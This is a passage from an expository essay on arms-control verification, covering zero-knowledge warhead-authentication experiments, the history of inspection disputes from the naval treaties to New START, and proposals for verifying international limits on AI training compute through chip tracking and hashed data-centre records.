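The counts vary randomly, and this variation must not reveal anything about the warhead either. Neutron counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The host preloads the detectors with neutrons, so the preload varies in the same way as the warhead's contribution. The total, which averages 1,000, therefore has a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), however much of it came from the warhead. If the host could instead put exactly 400 bubbles in a detector every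 time, only the 600 added by the warhead would vary. The standard deviation would then be about 24 (the square root of 600), and an inspector who saw enough counts could calculate the 600 from it.

### How fast confidence grows

A host that presents a fake and preloads one set of detectors to suit it has a 50% chance of passing one round. The chance of catching it within *n* rounds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75% for two rounds and 97% for five. This figure assumes the host is cheating, so it isn't the probability that the host is honest.

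Measurements are sometimes wrong, so the inspector needs somewhat more rounds. If a mismatch between item and preload goes undetected one time in ten, a cheating host has up to a 55% chance of passing each round, and the inspector will catch it within five rounds about 95% of the time. False alarms also add up. If a genuine item fails 5% of measurements, an honest host has a 40% chance of at least one failure over five rounds with two items. The parties therefore need to agree on how to retest.

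Testing several items at once is faster. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) consider ten items, one of them the reference, and ten sets of detectors that the inspector assigns at random. Suppose the other nine items are fakes and the host has prepared nine detector sets to suit them. Every set suits its item only if the tenth set is assigned to the reference, which happens one time in ten. If mismatches again escape notice one time in ten, the cheating goes undetected 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). The odds are the same with a single fake. They are worse for the host with five fakes, because there are 252 ways to choose which five sets go to the fakes and only one suits the host.

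Under the deterrence formula, an 81% chance of detection deters cheating if the gain from success is less than about four times the loss from being caught. A host that cheats also risks revealing some of its secrets, because the image is flat only when the item matches the preload.

### From simulated tungsten to steel cubes

Glaser, Barak and Goldston first tried the method in computer simulations, described in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. Their target was the British Test Object, a set of concentric rings about 19 centimetres across that contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. The fake had lead rings instead of tungsten ones. With *N* at 1,000 and a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of genuine items, the best statistical test needed only 60 to 65 detectors to miss fewer than 1% of fakes.

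Smaller changes are much harder to detect. According to the workshop paper, replacing 7% of the tungsten with lead in one place may require an *N* of 32,000 for a 95% chance of detection. That means exposing the detectors to 32 times as many neutrons, by measuring for longer, using a stronger source or using several sets of detectors in turn. The parties would have to agree on the smallest theft they need to detect before they could work out how long an inspection would take.

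Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven detectors behind it. They exposed each item ten times, for about four minutes each time, to reach an *N* of about 1,200. The deviation score in the table measures how far the seven counts differed from *N*. A genuine item should score about 7 on average.

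| Item under the hood | Deviation score | Chance that a genuine item would score this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The last fake would fail under a rule that rejects 5% of genuine items and pass under one that rejects 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes of this size. They tested each item from only one angle, at one neutron energy, and with no nuclear material, so the experiment is better evidence for the physics of the method than for its performance on warheads. They also made only one set of exposures per item, which is too few to measure how often the system would make a mistake.

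### Secret foils

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a different way to hide the measurement. High-energy X-rays pass through the warhead, where each isotope absorbs them at characteristic energies. The remaining rays hit a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. The foil re-emits some of the energy, which a single detector records.

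Suppose the detector reads 40. The warhead might have let through 40% of the rays at that energy with a full-strength foil, or 80% with a foil half as strong, and the inspector can't tell which. But if the reference and the test item give the same readings with the same foil from several random angles, the two items are very probably the same. A laboratory experiment demonstrated the principle in 2018.

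Lower-energy neutrons can also be used to inspect a warhead without revealing its design. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) estimates from simulations that a measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reports a test of the approach with a real neutron beam. It calculates that an inspector could at most work out the combined mass and composition of the object and the secret filter. Including one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would make that information too imprecise to be useful.

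How much the X-ray method hides depends partly on how many readings the inspector gets. Fichtlscherer and colleagues simulated simple spheres with up to three layers and recovered their structure from 1,030 single-number readings with 1% noise. They assumed a perfectly round object with a known centre and left out the secret foil, so they did not break the full scheme. They also note that a very small number of readings can't reveal an object's shape. A treaty would therefore need to limit the number of readings, even though each extra angle makes it harder to pass off a fake.

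### What the Sandia panel found

In September 2014, specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons, to look for flaws in the Princeton proposal. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with other instruments. But they pointed out that the test shows only that the items are the same, so a set of empty containers would all match.

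The test therefore depends on the reference item being a real warhead. Glaser and colleagues suggest taking it from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses at random, since a state is unlikely to keep dummies on its missiles. The panel replied that a host that expected the treaty could have installed a dummy beforehand. It suggested picking several warheads at random from a large missile field and comparing them with each other. To cheat, the host would need to have replaced a large part of its deterrent with identical dummies.

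The inspector also has to keep track of the reference afterwards. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues stress in a companion paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, that the Princeton method needs the reference itself at every inspection, not just a stored measurement of it. Somebody has to seal and guard a real warhead for as long as the treaty lasts, in a way that satisfies the inspector without letting the inspector near it.

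A second problem is that the host preloads the detectors in private and conducts the measurement. The panel worried that a host could present empty boxes with detectors that already held a flat image, and that the inspector might not be able to tell whether a measurement had taken place. A later version of the protocol by Philippe and colleagues addresses part of this problem. The inspector picks detectors from a larger batch and takes others home to test. Both sides monitor the beam with their own equipment, and the inspector can have used detectors reset and exposed again to see whether they still work.

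The panel's most awkward finding was that a failed test, meaning any result that isn't flat, reveals part of the preload and with it part of the warhead's image, even if the host is honest. If the warhead sits slightly out of line, its edges show up as pairs of high and low counts. If the beam fails to switch on, the detectors still hold the preload, and the inspector sees the entire complement of the secret image. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. A false alarm from random variation alone reveals nothing, but at first neither side would know that this was the cause. Because failed tests can reveal the image, the host also can't safely show that the instrument rejects fakes, which any inspector would want to see.

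One remedy is to mix up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector learns that some counts were wrong but not where. Another is to let the host look first. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests photographing the detectors on film and leaving the film undeveloped, as a sealed commitment, while the host examines the detectors in private. If the host finds nothing sensitive, it releases the detectors, and the inspector compares them with the photographs to make sure that nobody has changed them. But if the host refused to release them, the inspector would not know whether it was hiding a fake or a crooked container. The panel warned that letting the host withhold results would undo much of the benefit of the inspector's choice.

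Repeating a measurement is also slow. A cryptographer can run another round in a fraction of a second, but the panel expected each measurement to take between tens of minutes and several hours, and thought it unrealistic to take many more than tens of measurements per object. Tens of measurements are enough for the five rounds above, but leave less room for retests and extra angles.

### A detector with no secrets in it

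Marleau later designed an instrument that needs no preload. His *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (2025) argues that the Princeton and MIT systems still contain an information barrier, though a physical one, because the inspector can't examine the preloads or the foils.

In the simplest version of his design, a detector stands between two warheads, and a half-cylinder of shielding rotates around it. As the shield turns, it hides one warhead and exposes the other. If the two are identical, the count rate stays constant, because the detector gains from one side what it loses from the other. If they differ, the rate rises and falls. The actual shield has a more complicated pattern of holes, each half the inverse of the other, so that the count rate also responds to differences in shape.

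Marleau and Krentz-Wee (2017), in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol*, tested a prototype on two half-shells of plutonium dioxide, which together weighed about 380 grams. They placed the half-shells on opposite sides of the detector, first facing it the same way and then with one turned 90 degrees. A score that should be near zero for a constant rate was 0.018 at first and 0.229 after the turn. But when they resampled the data 10,000 times to see how much the scores would vary, the two sets overlapped. If both sets follow the bell curves fitted to them, the best cutoff would reject about one matching pair in six and accept about one mismatched pair in six. Marleau and Krentz-Wee expected longer measurements to separate the scores better. In a similar test with two small californium sources, the score took about 100 minutes to settle.

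The newer versions aim to make a useful comparison within an hour. They also replace the computer with a simple counter that sounds an alarm if the count falls outside an agreed range. Marleau's team tested them with radioactive sources that moved in circles to imitate rings. Matching pairs had radii of 5, 10 or 15 centimetres, and in mismatched pairs one ring's radius was 2 centimetres larger. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) report that the alarm rates over twenty trials agreed with their model, and they consider those rates high enough to encourage compliance.

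The inspector in these tests sees only whether an alarm has gone off, as with the earlier red and green lights. But the machine is now simple enough to open and check, and it holds no secrets before the inspection. It still needs a trusted reference warhead and careful alignment. If an inspector saved the data from many measurements, small fluctuations as the edges of the shield pass the detector could also reveal something about the design.

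### From one warhead to an arsenal

If a state declares 500 warheads and all of them match a genuine reference, the inspector knows that the state has at least 500 warheads of that type but, as with any declared stock, not whether it has others. Glaser and Goldston distinguish between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness, and their protocol addresses only correctness. Inspecting an arsenal with several types of warhead would also require a trusted reference for each type.

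The test is therefore more useful for treaties that require a state to dismantle warheads than for treaties that limit how many it may own. If a state had to dismantle 500 warheads, it would cheat by handing over fakes, which the test can catch. The inspector wouldn't need to test them all. If 50 of the 500 were fakes, a random sample of 20 would include at least one about 88% of the time. The inspector would then have to follow the genuine warheads from the test to the dismantling hall, so that nobody could swap them on the way. Under a limit, a state would cheat by leaving some warheads off its list, which the test can't catch.

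*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes the physical tests as limited, one-time measurements and proposes that states also exchange encrypted records and track their warheads over time. If a treaty required a record of every warhead and its location, a single warhead found anywhere else would prove a violation, but someone would still have to find it.

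## What the record of arms control shows

No treaty has yet required inspectors to authenticate a warhead. Most of the limits that rivals accepted covered things large enough to count from outside with spies, satellites, radar and listening posts. This kind of checking requires little from either side because the verifier needs nobody's permission and the prover reveals nothing it wasn't already revealing. The treaty term for the technical methods is "national technical means".

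Coe and Vaynman predict a closed deal, without inspectors, where outside observation is good enough. Where it isn't, they predict an open deal, with inspectors, if the inspectors would learn little beyond whether the state is complying, and no deal if they would learn too much. They compare these predictions with the arms talks between the world wars, several Cold War negotiations and the inspections of Iraq.

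### What an outsider can count

The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of the great powers' large warships from 1922 until the mid-1930s. The treaties didn't provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could report it long before it was ready to fight. The British Admiralty thought inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. A spy might miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty didn't think small excesses mattered.

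The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. An outsider could count military aircraft but could not tell how quickly an airliner factory might switch to bombers. In a country with conscription, any man of military age could soon become a soldier. Inspectors might have settled such questions. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the supervision had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement too.

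Britain refused permanent inspections, largely because its stocks of some war materials were dangerously low. It had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and a cabinet committee heard in 1933 that inspections would show France how little the guarantee was worth. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman's model covers only what an enemy could exploit, so it leaves out Britain's concern about what France would conclude.

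Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the conference records that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, which is another possible explanation for the pattern. The negotiators never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

Satellites later made missile silos almost as easy to count as battleships. In 1964 the United States proposed a "Freeze", which would have held both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current levels. The proposal included extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. A senior American official later said the inspections were no more acceptable to the Americans. Inspectors checking the part of a missile that carries the warhead might have learned about the warhead or the devices that help it get past defences.

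By 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I), the United States had dropped its demand for inspections and was relying on satellites. Satellites could reliably observe silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. This limit was easy to check, but it left both countries free to put several warheads on each missile, and both did.

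Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites, but satellites were not the only difference. In 1964 a freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse. American satellites had also been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so the change was in how much they could detect and how far officials trusted them. *The Verification Issue*, a critical account from the conservative Heritage Foundation, agrees that officials believed satellites had made Soviet secrecy much less valuable. But it also describes a relaxation of American standards. If that is right, SALT I became possible partly because the United States was willing to accept more doubt.

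In the test-ban talks, the superpowers agreed only to bans they could check from outside each other's territory. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which negotiators had been arguing over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union had wanted these inspections to be voluntary because it feared that compulsory ones would be used to collect information unrelated to testing. A top secret American paper from 1963 concluded that Soviet leaders mainly worried that inspectors would find targets for an attack on Soviet weapons.

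The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 because they did not threaten its other military capabilities. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that the Soviet Union did not object to inspections in principle.

### A scanner at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, Coe and Vaynman's main example of an open deal, eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Satellites alone could not verify compliance because these missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night.

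In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. Soviet negotiators believed the inspectors would look for weaknesses in Soviet weapons. American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept the proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have had access to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Critics in Washington called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviet Union could have asked to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

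One factory posed a problem for any narrower scheme because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which the treaty would allow. The two missiles looked much alike from the outside and had the same first stage. An inspector who opened every canister could have told them apart but would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25.

Sandia National Laboratories started work on the problem after the first round broke off. The solution was an X-ray scanner at the factory exit that measured the second stage through the closed canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a separate instrument that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons from their warheads. In both cases the inspectors needed to know only which missile they were looking at. The Soviet side watched closely to make sure they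 learned nothing else, and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

The United States knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. It accepted this because narrower inspections gave enough assurance with much less risk to American secrets.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were there. The political leaders overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access to the inside of missile factories, when the Americans had asked only to post inspectors at the gates. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs. In the last weeks of the talks, the United States wanted to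 keep inspectors out of some of its own sites.

Akhromeev's worry resembled the British Admiralty's, since both wanted to hide weakness. But Soviet leaders treated exposure as an embarrassment to the army, whereas British ministers had seen a danger to the country. So how severe the trade-off looks depends partly on who decides what counts as a secret. This makes Coe and Vaynman's theory harder to test, because one can always explain a refusal of inspections afterwards by saying the government must have thought the risk was severe. Mikhail Gorbachev changed much else in Soviet policy after he took power in 1985, and the scanner might have achieved little under his predecessors.

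### When inspectors could help the other side

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Outside observers could not confirm the suspension. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear program before the war, and afterwards it hid most of its biological program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Because of that history, the absence of evidence reassured nobody, and in 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that the programs were continuing.

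Inspectors would have needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office also guarded him, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

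Coe and Vaynman take this account largely from a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz. It conflicts with the one that Baliga and Sjöström relied on, in which Saddam maintained the doubts to deter his enemies. Koblentz found no evidence that Saddam wanted ambiguity to deter Iran, and ample evidence that he did not. The disagreement matters for the design of inspections, because inspectors who could not leak might have been acceptable to Saddam if he was protecting himself from a coup, but even they would have exposed a bluff.

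Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. They may be right, but this assumes that the United States wanted Saddam gone largely because of the weapons and would have left him in power once it was sure he had none.

The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations. In theory, a neutral inspectorate avoids the trade-off, because it can look at everything and report only whether the state is complying. But each side has to trust that the inspectorate will report violations and that the other side can't get access to what the inspectors learn.

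The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no permanent inspectorate. Satellite images can't show what a fermentation tank holds. Inspectors could learn more, but they would also see companies' production methods and governments' defences against biological attack. Negotiations on a verification protocol failed, and Daley names disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the reasons. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States turned down the chance to inspect Russian laboratories routinely, even after discovering that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret program, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

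The Biological Weapons Convention contradicts a strict reading of Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts no deal where nobody can check compliance. More than a hundred states signed the convention anyway. But the theory would lead one to expect cheating under such a deal, as happened with the Soviet weapons program.

### Telling uses apart, and what surrounds them

Nearly every technology that states have tried to limit also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the wider economy and the armed forces.

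A verifier has to look closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, a close look reveals a lot about other things. The verifier can cope with poor distinguishability when there is little else to see, and with deep integration when it can look from far away. When a technology has both problems, there is very little room for a check that is both informative and safe.

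Vaynman and Volpe's framework covers silos and biotechnology, as Daley explains. The table extends it to the other cases.

| What states tried to limit | Could an outsider identify it? | What else would inspectors see? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | War stocks and naval defences | Limits without inspectors |
| Missile silos | Yes | Warheads and other missile technology | Limits without inspectors |
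| Underground nuclear tests | Not always | Possible military targets | No limit in 1963 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Not reliably | Permitted missiles from the same factory | Ban with narrow inspections |
| Armies and air forces between the wars | Not reliably | War stocks and the aircraft industry | No limit |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Commercial processes and biodefence | Ban without an inspectorate |

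In the top two rows, there were secrets nearby, but verification did not require access to them. The INF case shows that whether two weapons can be told apart depends on the instruments available. The two missiles became easy to distinguish once engineers had built a suitable one.

States can also change what they promise. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Inspectors would then not have had to tell civilian lorries from army trucks, but the powers would have had to do without civilian lorries too. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was less drastic. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, where inspectors would learn little of military value, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives used in nuclear weapons.

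Civilian industry is only one source of collateral information. In the INF talks, the difficulty was telling two military missiles apart. In Iraq, the sensitive information was how to reach the head of state. In these cases, asking which other secrets an inspection might reveal, as Coe and Vaynman do, is more useful than asking how much civilian industry uses the item being inspected.

### How much doubt is too much?

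Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarizes, treats numbers such as three or seven inspections a year as political judgments. No seismologist calculated that either number was enough. Scientists can measure an instrument's error rate, but they can't determine how much of the remaining risk a government should accept.

Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban warned that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered depended on the local geology and on whether anyone could dig such a cavity in secret. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the digging would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

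*The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines verification as adequate if it would detect any militarily significant cheating in time to cancel the cheater's advantage. Politicians still have to decide what is significant and how much time they need. The same work observes that states have often made impossible demands to stall or end negotiations. The physicist Allan Krass wrote in 1985 that arguments about verification often stand in for disagreements about military doctrine and about arms control itself (quoted in Glaser 2020, *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*).

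Coe and Vaynman's own evidence supports this to some extent. They report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Perkovich's *No Losers* gives a similar account of how the INF talks began. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed eliminating the missiles altogether, partly because it needed to look interested in arms control to get Congress to fund new weapons. Six years later, to general surprise, the Soviet Union agreed.

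Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels over verification matter only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were safe, both countries could accept whatever level of monitoring satisfied their most suspicious politicians. This is a good answer when those politicians fear cheating, but not when they oppose the agreement itself and will always find another doubt.

A second rival explanation is that states refuse limits because they hope to win. James Cameron argues that American beliefs about nuclear superiority affected the United States' willingness to pursue arms control, and John Maurer argues that the United States favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement that preserves its lead. But the other side would have to accept permanent inferiority.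 Japan accepted an inferior position for a time between the wars, then abandoned the naval treaties. The Soviet Union objected to the Freeze partly because it was behind. Such disputes would remain even if checking were free and revealed no secrets.

Enforcement is a third difficulty. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. It also violated SALT II by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting data from missile tests. Neither agreement collapsed, although many Americans wanted to withdraw from both (Egel and Vaynman, 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*). The superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the violations were unresolved, and settled them only in 1989.

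The loss *L* from being caught, in the deterrence formula, was small, so even certain detection might not have deterred construction of the radar. But the United States kept agreements that it still found useful. Negotiators of later agreements tried to make a penalty possible without ending the deal. The agreement with Iran, for example, allowed the other parties to restore sanctions if Iran broke its terms, and to lift them again if it returned to compliance.

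The side that verifies an agreement can also be the one that withdraws from it. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran deal in 2018, although checks had shown that Russia and Iran were complying. Those checks did not protect either country against a US withdrawal.

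The evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory has limits. They chose the cases, aiming for variety in period, weapon and type of state. The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure what share of arms control negotiations the cases cover. They looked at essentially every possible deal in the Iraqi and interwar cases. For the Cold War, they documented two pairs of negotiations in detail. In each pair a failure came before a success, as the theory predicts, but it is hard to know how many other pairs would fit as well.

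The archives are also uneven. British cabinet papers are open, but some American intelligence documents are heavily redacted, and much of what is known about Soviet deliberations comes from memoirs. A government that disliked an agreement for other reasons could claim to fear spying. Vaynman also co-wrote *Dual Use Deception* and *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, so neither is independent support for the theory.

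### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped earlier. Russia suspended its part in them in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. In the speech announcing the suspension, Vladimir Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this objection, whatever his other motives were.

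The end of the limits themselves is harder to explain this way. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked out a new framework, and Donald Trump declined. With inspections already suspended, the two countries would have monitored each other's compliance mainly by satellite. The American government said it wanted a new agreement that included China.

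Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported from Moscow that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making more proposals.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They agreed no limits and, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. China therefore has little reason to accept a limit at present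 levels. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The three powers seem unable to agree on what to promise, and do not seem to have discussed how to check it.

The treaty's expiry also weakened satellite monitoring, the least demanding form of checking. Satellites need no permission to observe, but they had relied on a promise not to obstruct them. American and Russian arms agreements had forbidden each side to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites since 1972. The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* points out that these formal prohibitions would lapse along with New START. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* proposes a separate treaty to restore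 them and extend them to commercial satellites.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests "cooperative technical means", in which satellites would replace on-site inspectors and the monitored state would help make visible what needs checking. A 2025 report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that states could demonstrate restraint even without a treaty, using open data and widely available monitoring tools. A state could show this way that it had dismantled particular missiles, but not that it had no others.

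## Checking promises about AI development

The nearest AI counterpart to a limit on missiles is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Daley's test case is a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and open it to monitoring. Each side would in effect promise that none of its undeclared runs exceeded the limit. It is hard to check that something hasn't happened, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work.

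Some laws already set thresholds for the computation used to train AI models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (mostly additions and multiplications). But regulators rely on the developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check of these figures in the European Union, the United States or Britain.

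The next table shows roughly how long a run would take if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

To check the promise, a verifier has to find out whether the prover has any undeclared data centres, whether the declared ones did any undeclared work, and whether the declared work was what the prover said it was. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem in much the same way.

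### Finding the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think it is feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Both sides of an agreement would have to trust the factories' records, and each would learn how much computing power the other was adding.

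Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI searched for them using permits, company documents and satellite images. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, it traced 15.7 million to an owner but located the buildings for only 15%. It looked only for large sites, and a treaty could require owners to declare the rest. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the limit falls.

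Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment, but they may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, which gives intelligence agencies and whistleblowers that long to expose it. They would have about a month for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

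Training spread over several linked sites is even harder to find. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes recent papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted an international agreement to restrict AI training. In one of them, Robi Rahman calculates that sites too small to require monitoring could together exceed every existing or proposed limit. The hardware for 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $4 billion, which a determined state could afford. Rahman recommends tracking chips, supporting whistleblowers and limiting unregistered hardware.

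Inspectors can visit the sites they know about, count the chips and see how they are connected. This needs little new technology, but according to Daley, inspectors might also learn such things as how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

A treaty could also let inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention grants this right, but no state has used it, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, states don't invoke this kind of right against a country with a powerful patron. The publication proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. No state would then have to make an accusation, but every false alarm would open an honest state's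 site to inspectors.

### Recording what goes in and out

A declared data centre could still do undeclared work. To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips compute, but that is what the owner most wants to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "digital perimeter" that would keep a coded record of a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a design for a device that could produce such a record. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes how the rest of the system might work.

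The record consists of hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the code or to find other data with the same code. A hash can therefore commit someone to data without revealing it.

1. Devices on every cable into the data centre copy the traffic and compute hashes of it.
2. The verifier receives the hashes, and the prover keeps the traffic.
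3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover feeds the matching traffic into computers in a sealed room on its own premises. These check it against the hashes, re-run the work it describes and test whether that work was allowed.
5. The room releases an answer in an agreed form, such as "no violation found".

The prover can't invent a harmless record after learning what the verifier will check, because the hashes have already committed it to the original. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so cheating that escapes detection at first could still be caught later.

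Large violations take fewer random checks to detect than small ones. If a prover misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there are. An undeclared training run would probably affect a much larger share of the records. If it affected a tenth of them, 30 checks would give the same 96% chance.

The record covers only what crossed the cables, so it can't show that the chips did nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop a cheat from getting the results of secret work out of the building, which requires guards and sensors to make sure that the recorded cables are the only way out.

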